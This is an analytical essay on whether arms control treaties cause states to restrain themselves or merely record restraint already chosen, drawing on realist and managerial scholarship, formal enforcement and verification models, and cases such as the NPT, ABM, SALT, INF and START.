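# Whether arms control treaties cause restraint or merely codify it

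## What it would mean for a treaty to cause restraint

An arms control treaty is a written agreement in which states accept limits on the weapons they may develop, test, produce, keep or use. Some treaties set ceilings, as the American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s did for missile launchers. Others, such as the Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997), ban a class of weapon entirely. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The NPT has 191 parties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, which also reports that the Soviet Union kept biological weapons in breach of the 1975 ban and that Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention that bans them. Still, most members of most of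 these treaties have complied with them.

High compliance with a treaty does not show that the treaty caused restraint. The legal scholar Louis Henkin observed that nearly all nations keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all the time, and he concluded, roughly, that treaties work. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that Henkin's observation would be just as true if international law had no influence, so long as states wrote rules to match what they were already doing. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at about what the industry wanted to catch. Governments kept the quotas almost perfectly (though it later emerged that the Soviet Union may have done so by falsifying its figures), and whaling hardly changed. Raustiala thinks the NPT works the same way for many of its members,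 which would not be building nuclear weapons anyway.

Speed limits show the opposite pattern, since most drivers break them but they still slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists doing more than 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. However, most of the fast drivers came from out of state, and the freedom to speed may have attracted some of them.

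Compliance, meaning conduct that conforms to a rule, is weak evidence that the rule changed anything. It is weaker still between states than within them, because states write their own rules and no majority can impose a treaty on a state that refuses it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares governments to school orchestras. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time can still make few mistakes if it switches from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn, and anyone who counts only the mistakes will conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money. Some scholars have since advised colleagues to ignore compliance altogether, which Putnam (2019) calls an over-correction. Breaches are still informative, because a government that cheats on a limit shows that it wanted to do something the limit prohibited.

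Restraint here means that a state does not build, test, keep or use a weapon when it could. Codification means that a treaty records restraint that states had already chosen, without adding to it.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Governments sign a treaty once negotiators have settled the text, but signing a major arms treaty does not usually bind a state. The state accepts the treaty as binding later, by ratifying it, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. From the time it signs, however, a state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

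According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, treaties among many states commonly enter into force only after a fixed number have consented, and some also require the consent of a particular category of states. This can take a long time. The Vienna Convention dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith. A state that never joins has no obligations under it, though the same rule may come to bind that state as customary law.

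A party may withdraw from a treaty on the terms the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends the state's future obligations under the treaty, but not any duty it also owes under another rule of international law.

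A moratorium is a declared halt with no treaty behind it, so it has none of this machinery, and the government that declared it may end it at will. Governments can also make written promises to one another that they do not intend as law. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now drafting guidance on how to tell such political agreements from treaties. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that, as of June, the commission's drafting committee held that these agreements create no rights or obligations under international law, and that a document's status depends on what the participants intended, whatever its label. A clause disclaiming legal force is normally enough to show that they did not intend to be legally bound, unless other provisions contradict it. The boundary is less clear for promises by a single state. The United Nations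 guide notes that Egypt's 1957 declaration on running the Suez Canal was treated as a binding engagement.

These looser promises are useful for comparison. If states keep a moratorium for decades as faithfully as they keep treaties, legal obligation cannot fully explain their conduct.

### The treaty effect

What matters, then, is a difference:

*treaty effect = what a state does under the treaty − what it would have done without it*

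A treaty's effect on a state's arsenal is the difference between the arsenal the state has and the counterfactual, which is the arsenal it would have had without the treaty. For example, an imaginary state with 1,000 missiles might join a treaty that caps it at 800 and have exactly 800 five years later. It has complied fully and cut 200 missiles. If its generals had planned to scrap 200 ageing missiles anyway, the counterfactual is also 800 and the treaty had no effect. If they had planned to build up to 1,400, the treaty reduced the arsenal by 600 missiles, three times the visible cut. If the state had cheated and kept 900, it would be in breach, but against a counterfactual of 1,400 the treaty would still have reduced its arsenal by 500.

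Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Raustiala describes this counterfactual as the analyst's best guess about the likely course of events, and prefers a natural experiment, in which one thing changes while most others stay the same, in the rare cases where one exists. Analysts have to make a separate guess for each state and each period, because the same treaty can restrain in some cases and codify in others.

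The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against incoming missiles, partly caused restraint and partly codified it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) traces the American side. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted a dozen defensive sites. The Senate approved funding for the first phase, two sites, only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they began to press for a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low number. In April 1970 American negotiators offered a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once. Up to that point, the limit codified what Congress would fund.

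Then Laird came to believe that Congress might fund four sites after all, and the Pentagon tried unsuccessfully to reopen the terms. The treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. By the late 1990s the Clinton administration wanted defences that the treaty forbade and asked Russia to amend it, but Russia refused. A limit that had required the United States to give up little in 1970 was now an obstacle to a later administration. It is harder to judge whether the treaty ever restrained Moscow. Some American officials meant it to, but Soviet documentary evidence is limited, and Moscow accepted low numbers so quickly that it may have had no major plans to build.

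A treaty may also suit the states that design it while constraining others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but allowed underground tests. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the treaty served a goal Washington and Moscow shared, keeping West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, because a new nuclear state would find it far harder to develop a weapon without atmospheric tests. The American defense secretary also told the Senate that the United States was better at underground testing and might widen its lead.

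Which counterfactual seems plausible depends partly on what one thinks drives states' behavior, and three schools of thought recur in this debate. Realists argue that because no authority stands above states, each must provide for its own security. On this view, a state signs treaties that suit its power and interests and abandons them when those change.

Institutionalists also assume that states are self-interested, but think that they often miss gains from cooperation because they lack information and trust. A treaty can supply some of both through verification (the inspections, data exchanges and sensors that parties use to check on one another) and by putting a state's reputation at risk. Downs and Jones describe reputation as the linchpin of the theory.

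Constructivists think a state's interests are shaped by what its government learns, from law and from other governments, about how a respectable state behaves. On this view, a weapon that was once merely costly can become shameful to own.

### Four tests

Since the counterfactual is out of sight, the evidence for it has to be indirect. Four questions are worth putting to any treaty.

The easiest test of whether a treaty caused restraint is to compare the date of the government's own decision with the dates when talks opened and the treaty was signed, ratified and brought into force. If a government renounced a weapon before anyone had proposed a treaty, the treaty did not cause the renunciation. It may still be the reason that no later government reversed the decision, which this test cannot show. The test can also miss restraint that a treaty did cause, because governments tend to comply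 before they ratify so as not to start out in breach. Raustiala gives an example from monetary law, where states delayed accepting a demanding rule until they could meet it and used the rule as a target in the meantime. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before ratification of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to reduce them, and count this against the protocol's importance. They may be right, but the dates would be the same if countries had made the cuts because they expected the protocol.

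A treaty's depth is the distance between what it requires and what the state would otherwise have done. In the invented case above, with 1,400 missiles on the way and a cap of 800, the depth is 600, whether or not the state obeys. Downs and colleagues build a formal model in which deeper treaties need heavier punishments to hold. They also offer two rough baselines for measuring depth: the situation at signature, or the trend of the preceding years carried forward. Procurement plans and budgets are better where they survive. A shallow treaty cannot have changed much at the time, but baselines can become unreliable. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40, which is deep by either measure. However, the Soviet Union, whose past production supplies half of the baseline, ceased to exist that same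 year. Depth also changes over time. Economic collapse in the former Soviet states brought perfect compliance with many environmental treaties, because factories that had cut production polluted less, and Raustiala expected breaches once the economies recovered. A ban on missile defences is likewise shallower when they barely work than thirty years later, when the technology has improved.

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside the NPT and all have nuclear weapons, while nearly all of the treaty's members have none. Much of that contrast is a selection effect, because willing states are the ones that join and a government determined to have the bomb has good reason to stay out. Statisticians try to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that resembled them beforehand. In a single case, the most informative states are those that joined reluctantly. If they gave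 up something they wanted, the treaty may be a cause, though rarely the only one, because reluctant states usually get something in return for joining. When West Germany accepted the 1963 test ban, the United States also undertook to keep a sizeable force on German soil more or less permanently, and Cameron notes that historians still dispute whether West Germany wanted nuclear weapons at all. Holdouts, the states that stay outside a treaty most others have joined, are also informative when they behave like members. They never accepted a legal duty that could explain their restraint, but the treaty might still have contributed to it if other states' membership has raised the stigma, the social and diplomatic penalty, of having the weapon.

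Withdrawal from a treaty is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in this field, but states choose when to leave, and they tend to leave once they have decided to do what the treaty forbids. In December 2001 the George W. Bush administration gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and a wave of missile defense testing and deployment followed. On Maurer's account, American opinion had shifted during the 1990s, as the technology matured and smaller states acquired missiles, so the surge after 2001 does not show what the United States would have built in 1980 without a treaty. The years between that shift and the withdrawal are better evidence of the treaty's effect, because the United States then wanted missile defenses that the treaty forbade and did without them.

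A state's behavior after its partner quits a treaty is better evidence of the treaty's effect than its behavior after quitting itself, because the state did not choose the timing of its partner's exit. The same reasoning applies to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, although it was a political agreement and not a treaty. The United States left in 2018, and Iran then expanded its nuclear work. This suggests that the deal had been restraining Iran, but two things changed at once, because the American withdrawal also brought back the sanctions whose removal had been Iran's reward.

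The hardest result to interpret is when a state leaves a treaty and its behavior does not change. The state may never have wanted the weapon. Or years of membership may have produced lock-in, in which the stocks are gone, the experts have retired, a domestic law prohibits the weapon, and the government would have to restart the program almost from nothing.

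## The argument that treaties record decisions already taken

### The realist case

Realists make the broadest case that treaties only codify restraint. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, defines an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, which covers an arms control treaty. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some military power it could use to attack, and that no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change from benign to hostile. He also assumes that states want above all to survive and plan rationally for it, though they sometimes miscalculate. In his account, states often cooperate under these conditions, but the great powers write the rules to suit themselves. Mearsheimer concludes that institutions reflect the distribution of power, have no independent effect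 on what states do, and matter "only on the margins".

Mearsheimer was attacking theories that credit institutions with preventing war. A treaty could prevent missile deployments without making war less likely, so his conclusion about peace doesn't settle whether treaties restrain states. But his reasoning implies that if powerful states write limits to fit their own plans, the limits should require them to give up little, and the states should abandon the limits when their plans change.

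In *House of Cards*, the strategist Colin Gray (1992) applied similar reasoning to weapons. He argued that the more motivated two nations are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their arms. Nations on good terms can agree on limits easily, but they hardly need them. Gray called this the arms control paradox. In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, his colleague Payne (2020) quotes the phrase that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". Gray took his evidence from the agreements of the 1920s and 1930s and from the American-Soviet talks, and joked that when peace breaks out, arms control cannot be far behind. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, similarly thought that relations between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War shaped arms control much more than arms control shaped those relations.

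Gray thought the problem lay in the motives for acquiring weapons. His article *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1993) describes how the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian banned the export of weapons to the barbarians in 455. Gray compares this ban with the NPT and with a 1987 arrangement to restrict trade in missile technology, and calls all of them inconveniences to a determined buyer. But an inconvenience is still a treaty effect, and it could be a large one for a state with little money and few engineers.

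Gray's account of the Soviet Union is more specific. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in the posthumous collection *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he describes a Soviet military that built to five-year plans and responded much more to the overall level of American defense spending than to any particular American weapon. American negotiators had assumed that both governments wanted to spend less on defense and settle at a steady level, so that each could predict the other's forces. Gray thought only Washington wanted this. If he was right, Moscow would have signed only limits that did not change its plans.

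The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that Gray and Payne co-founded, still publishes this argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, repeats Gray's claim that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States neither wants nor needs a treaty with Britain or France. Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States defends, and Trachtenberg doubts that either would accept a limit that mattered. He would keep talking to them but would not negotiate. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, lists five American fallacies, including the beliefs that negotiation itself improves relations and that American restraint brings restraint from rivals. Many American officials expected the ABM Treaty to slow the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles, but it continued. When the United States left the treaty in 2002,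 some expected a new arms race, but the United States and Russia signed an agreement to reduce their long-range nuclear forces.

Both examples count against a popular theory of how treaties work, in which one side's restraint calms the other. They do not show that the ABM Treaty failed to restrain missile defenses, which were what it limited. Dodge writes that the United States keeps treaties to the letter and gives up programs that might offend even their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore inconvenient limits and use treaties to block American weapons. Trachtenberg says that Moscow wanted the ABM Treaty in order to hold back American technology. Both are therefore claiming that treaties cause restraint, not just codify it, but on the wrong side. The Soviet cheating that both stress is also hard to reconcile with codification, since it suggests that at least some limits were stricter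 than Moscow had planned for itself.

Gray's paradox is also hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any agreement between enemies as unimportant. The claim can be tested only if there is a separate way to judge importance. The timing of some agreements also counts against it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, was signed in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed, although Payne writes that American hopes for arms control were largely frustrated until the collapse. Gray's defenders could fairly answer that relations were already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev.

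Fear is a different explanation for the timing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that great powers take an interest in arms control when the consequences of failing to agree look serious, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to make the danger of nuclear war vivid. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Limited Test Ban Treaty both followed within a year, while the two governments were still hostile to each other. If this is right, hostility can be a reason to agree, provided that leaders have been frightened enough.

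### Why easy treaties are easy to keep

Political scientists have a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's hostility. It began as a reply to the managerial school, whose best-known members are the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007), the Chayeses argue that states very often breach treaties without having decided to. The wording may be vague, the government may lack the means to carry out what it promised, or social and economic changes may be beyond its control. Managerialists recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They see little place for punishment because they consider it expensive and coercive, and think it may set off a long cycle of retaliation.

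Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high and that states rarely punish one another for breaches, but they dispute the inference that punishment is unnecessary. They suggest that states may comply because they choose treaties that demand little of them, as a school orchestra makes few mistakes when it chooses easier pieces.

States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a limit that they expect somebody to break. High compliance without punishment could mean that states will keep any promise they make, but it could also mean that they make only promises that need no enforcement. In the second case, the record doesn't show how they would treat a more demanding treaty.

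Telling these apart requires controlling for difficulty, which Downs and colleagues do using a treaty's depth. Ideally, they would measure depth as the share of the possible gains from cooperation that a treaty captures. Since nobody knows what the ideal treaty would look like, they instead use the difference between what a treaty requires and what its parties would have done without it.

### How much punishment a deep treaty needs

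The formal part of the argument is a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Two states both do better if both hold back, yet each can do better still for a time by cheating while the other holds back. Suppose that a state can cheat for one period before the other side notices. The other side then abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods, after which both go back to it. In standard notation, the state will keep the treaty if:

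*D(x) − C(x) ≤ (C(x) − N) · δ(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ)*

Here x is the depth of the treaty, such as the percentage by which it cuts tariffs or missiles. C(x) is the state's payoff per period when both sides comply. D(x) is its payoff in the one period when it cheats while the other side is still complying. N is its payoff per period when neither side cooperates, and T is the number of periods the punishment lasts. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. A patient state has a δ close to 1.

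The left side of the inequality is the gain from cheating once. On the right, C(x) − N is what the state loses in each period of punishment, and the remaining term is the sum of the discount factors for those periods, δ + δ² + … + δ^T. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85, for two periods of punishment, and 0.95/0.05, or 19, for endless punishment. Two periods of punishment therefore deter a state only if its gain from cheating is no more than about 1.85 times its loss per period. If the gain is more than 19 times that loss, even losing the treaty permanently will not deter it.

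An invented example shows why deeper treaties are harder to enforce. A shallow treaty is worth 2 per period to a state, and cheating would bring a one-time gain of 3. The state would lose 3.7, after discounting, from two periods of punishment, so it complies. A deeper treaty is worth 6 per period, but cheating would bring a gain of 24. The state would lose only 11.1 from two periods of punishment, so it cheats. To deter cheating, the other side would have to threaten five periods of punishment, for a loss of 25.8.

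Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs if they did not cooperate. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of punishment, but even a threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

The 37.19 percent figure depends on the payoffs they chose for their example, so it can't be applied to missiles. The discount factor, δ, also matters. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the multiplier for endless punishment would fall from 19 to 1, and a state could profit from breaking even modest treaties. Governments that fear for their survival, as they do in Mearsheimer's theory, may well put that little weight on the future.

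Punishment in this model can be any response that hurts the cheater enough to deter cheating, including a refusal to cooperate on an unrelated matter, as when Henry Kissinger linked arms talks to other dealings with Moscow. It need not be fair or proportionate, or come from a court or a clause in the treaty. Some treaties need no punishment. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the example of rules for handling emergencies at sea, where each country may prefer its own version but gains nothing by departing from the one all have adopted. Such treaties are self-enforcing, and they raise the overall compliance rate for treaties.

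Threats to punish violations are harder to organize when a treaty has many members, because a breach that endangers one region may not concern states in another. Roberts (2001) observes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members took little in restoring Iraq's. Downs and colleagues suggest a different reason why many deep agreements have few members. The founders may keep out states that would often need to break the rules, so that the rest can set a higher standard and enforce it.

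### How deep were the nuclear treaties?

If the argument is right, treaties with weak enforcement should require little of the states that sign them. Downs and colleagues look for this pattern in the arms agreements that the United States has signed since 1945, and the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are among their main examples.

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles, and the agreement did little to stop either from improving the weapons it had.

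SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant reductions in launchers and bombers, but it let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, each aimed at a separate target, by 40 percent between signature and 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, could grow by 50 to 70 percent. The disarmament scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Downs and colleagues quote, found "a remarkable compatibility" between these limits and the programs both sides had already planned.

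How much restraint SALT II appears to have required also depends heavily on the unit counted. The treaty had some depth when measured in launchers, but it permitted a build-up in warheads, which are what would have destroyed cities.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that three later agreements look different. The INF Treaty eliminated the missiles it covered. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 sharply reduced tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear forces. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 also looks deep, with cuts of 30 to 40 percent, though its counting rules left out some weapons. None of the three had much formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues are inclined to accept them as deep treaties that needed little enforcement, and they do not claim that no such treaties exist.

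They then hesitate because the baselines come from a Soviet state that no longer existed when they wrote. They remark that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's conduct after the Second World War with its conduct during it. If political collapse would have shrunk the Soviet arsenal anyway, the treaties recorded a reduction that was already under way.

This doubt is reasonable for START, whose reductions came almost entirely after the Soviet Union had broken up. It also has some force for CFE. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, which entered into force in June 1988, when the Soviet government and its alliance in Eastern Europe were still in place. To extend the doubt to that treaty, one would have to argue that Gorbachev's change of policy, rather than the collapse, would have removed the missiles without a treaty. That is possible, but it is a guess about one leader's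 intentions, and it differs from the guess that Downs and colleagues make.

### Where the argument is weak

A shallow treaty can still be worth having. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time, and a freeze that removes no weapons may still provide stability. Military planners who do not know how many missiles the other side will have in ten years tend to prepare for a high number. A ceiling they trust lets them prepare for a lower one. Gray would reply that only the Americans valued this predictability, but it could still have changed what they built, which would be an effect of the treaty.

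This also exposes a problem with the baseline. For SALT I, Downs and colleagues compare the limits with each side's position and plans at signature. By that standard the United States gave up nothing. The Soviet Union was still adding launchers, however, so the freeze had some depth for Moscow if the baseline is the 1972 trend carried forward. Plans at signature also don't show what either side would have built later in reaction to the other. A treaty that matched both sides' plans could still have prevented a great deal if they would otherwise have frightened each other into an arms race. The plans may also have taken the coming treaty into account, in which case a match between plans and limits is not evidence that the treaty had no effect. Downs and colleagues call both of their baselines "quite crude", but for a different reason. Their concern is that a treaty will look shallower than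 it is where little cooperation is possible.

Shallow treaties may also have causes other than weak enforcement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must agree on which treaty to sign before they face the problem of enforcing it. A government that cares a great deal about the future is easier to hold to a treaty, because it has more to lose from punishment. But it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for a long time. States may therefore end up with a shallow treaty because neither side will give way on the terms of a deeper one, even though both would have kept it.

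The argument works best as an account of the average treaty. Downs and colleagues' appendix of American agreements runs from the NPT to a 1992 accord on armored blankets, with many hotlines, notification procedures and protocols in between. Most of these were never going to change the size of any state's arsenal, so neither the high rate of compliance with them nor their shallowness is good evidence about whether treaties can restrain states. Whether a treaty has ever caused restraint depends on the few that placed heavy demands on states.

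The model allows deep treaties, but only with a credible threat behind them. The INF Treaty and START had one, though not in their text, because either superpower could have started building again if the other had cheated. On this reading, the two treaties fit the inequality well enough and contradict only the narrower expectation that deep cooperation needs formal penalties. But the same threat was available in the 1970s and did not make SALT deep, so enforcement cannot be the whole explanation.

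Downs and colleagues have some better evidence from outside arms control. They report a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect) between the depth of environmental agreements and the extent of their enforcement. That is a strong association, but states choose their enforcement clauses just as they choose their targets. Governments that fully intend to make deep cuts lose little by accepting harsh penalties, so the clauses may be a sign of their resolve more than a cause of it.

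### The managerial reply

The Chayeses can answer the orchestra story because they never relied on counting violations. In *On Compliance* they say that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance with treaties. They treat the claim that states generally keep their agreements, and the opposite claim that states break them whenever it benefits them, as rival working assumptions, not findings. The charge that they misread the statistics therefore does not apply to them, although Downs and colleagues describe the managerial school as resting on a finding that states generally comply. In this form, however, the managerial view cannot show that any particular treaty restrained anybody.

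The two schools disagree about why a rule on oil tankers succeeded. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Managerialists credit the design of the rule, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks much more easily than whether it has dumped oil at night. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, because ports could refuse or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator some $20,000.

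Both explanations are probably true, and neither supports the idea that treaties only codify. An enforced rule led shipowners to buy equipment that they had strong reasons not to buy. Downs and colleagues would predict this, while Mearsheimer's account makes it unlikely. The case may not carry over to arms control, however, because ports can detain ships but have no such power over nuclear-armed states.

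Openness between states has some of the same effect, because it lowers D(x), the payoff from cheating, in the inequality. If inspectors discover a violation within a month, the cheater gains a month's advantage instead of a year's. A treaty can then require more restraint without threatening heavier punishment. The managerial school sees this as a reason to put effort into transparency before sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

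The American strategist Fred Iklé had made the same objection in 1961, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that detection alone would not deter a violator who expected to escape the consequences. As Roberts recounts, Iklé also thought it inadequate merely to restore the earlier military balance, because a cheater who was caught would be no worse off than before the treaty, while one who escaped notice would gain an advantage. He wanted the other parties to show they were ready to spend more on defense and risk a sharper arms competition.

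The Chayeses argue that a treaty needs only a level of compliance that is acceptable given what it is meant to protect. American officials made a similar distinction during the Cold War between Soviet cheating that could alter the military balance and breaches that only cast doubt on Moscow's word. By that standard, inspectors can miss many smaller violations as long as they catch any militarily significant one early enough for a response.

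## How a treaty could change what states do

A legal commitment could lead a state not to do something it otherwise would have in four ways. It could provide information through inspections, make it expensive for later governments to return to a weapon, put the state's reputation and its other bargains at risk, or add to the stigma of having the weapon. All four may affect the same state at once, which makes them hard to separate, but they should leave different evidence and fail under different conditions.

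### Restraint in exchange for restraint

Two rivals may each be willing to go without a weapon as long as the other does too. Each government's choice then depends on the other's, so a treaty between them would not merely codify decisions they had already made. The treaty sets the limit, monitoring shows each side whether the other is complying, and the prospect of a matching build-up deters both from cheating.

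If a treaty works this way, the conduct of its parties should move together, and a breach by one should lead the other to stop complying. A state that had given up the weapon for its own reasons would continue to do without it even after the other side's breach. Some of the best evidence comes from the laws of war, because every war gives states many chances to break them. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. According to The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, his data cover pairs of enemies in the interstate wars from 1899 to 1991 and score each country's compliance in nine areas, such as the treatment of prisoners. If ratification only recorded what each state already meant to do, it should not matter whether the enemy had ratified too. But enemies that both ratify may be alike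 in other ways, so some of this could be a selection effect.

Morrow (2014) attributes the pattern to the expectations that ratification creates. Each side enters the war believing that both will follow the rules, and the threat of a response in kind supports that belief. According to *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), the law of war developed from rules that applied only between parties with matching commitments, and it lets a party respond to a breach by suspending its own compliance.

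Reciprocity breaks down when a government cannot tell whether its enemy has broken the rules on purpose. Soldiers sometimes kill prisoners without orders, and the other side may take this for policy and retaliate. A gas attack is harder to mistake for indiscipline. This may partly explain why states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, while limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, a pattern Morrow (2009) observes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*.

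### What inspectors learn

In peacetime, it is often harder to see whether a rival is complying. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, since a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections. They try to explain why so many states refuse.

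Their model has one state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it. In each period, the state can pay a cost, k, to try to develop a weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. The rival can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, all of which are expensive. Alternatively, the two can make a deal in which the state does not arm and the rival gives it better terms on whatever they are disputing. Suppose first that the state admits no inspectors. The rival then depends on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, which detect an unfinished attempt with probability τ. In slightly simplified notation, a deal is possible if:

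*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

S is what the deal saves the two sides by preventing an arms race or a war, and it is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the rival caught and punished it. δ is the discount factor, as before. The right side is the expected profit from one secret attempt. The left side is the reward the state expects to forfeit. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon immediately becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it.

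The detection rate needed to keep a state in the deal can rise steeply with the state's skill. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 2, G is 10, k is 0.2 and δ is 0.95. A novice state with a 10 percent chance of success in each period will keep the deal if its rival can detect at least 33 percent of unfinished attempts. If the state is skilled and has a 20 percent chance, the rival must be able to detect at least 87 percent.

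If spies and satellites provide only a 20 percent chance of detection, either state would have to admit inspectors to get a deal. But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few shells it holds. Suppose they could raise the chance of detection to 50 percent without learning anything useful in a war. The novice could then get a deal. The skilled state would have to open itself further, and at some point its rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If that point comes before the chance of detection reaches 87 percent, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

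Without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A rival with perfect monitoring would immediately see any attempt to arm. It might respond slowly, but no more slowly than without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing.

Iraq is their clearest example of failure. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide weapons programs and to guard Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have helped it find weak points in Saddam's security. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden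 weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Fear of a coup explains the choice of sites better than Iraq's plan to resume its programs does.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington and London, with no provision for inspection. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit. Allied inspectors had already done this in defeated Germany. But Britain did not want anyone to discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and American officials worried about what Japan would learn of their defenses in the Philippines.

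This pattern helps to distinguish reciprocity from codification. If treaties only recorded decisions already taken, they should cover weapons that states had stopped wanting, whereas if restraint depends on seeing the other side's restraint, they should cover weapons that each side can count. The interwar agreements fit the second prediction, though the two can overlap, since a government may no longer want to pay for the ships that its rivals can easily count.

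The same reasoning could also explain why SALT I, the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, was shallow. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to verify one. By 1972 satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, and the two governments limited what satellites could count. Downs and colleagues would attribute the shallow terms to weak enforcement, but the limits of satellite photography may have mattered as much.

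The INF Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants. In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, because they came to think that their military opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

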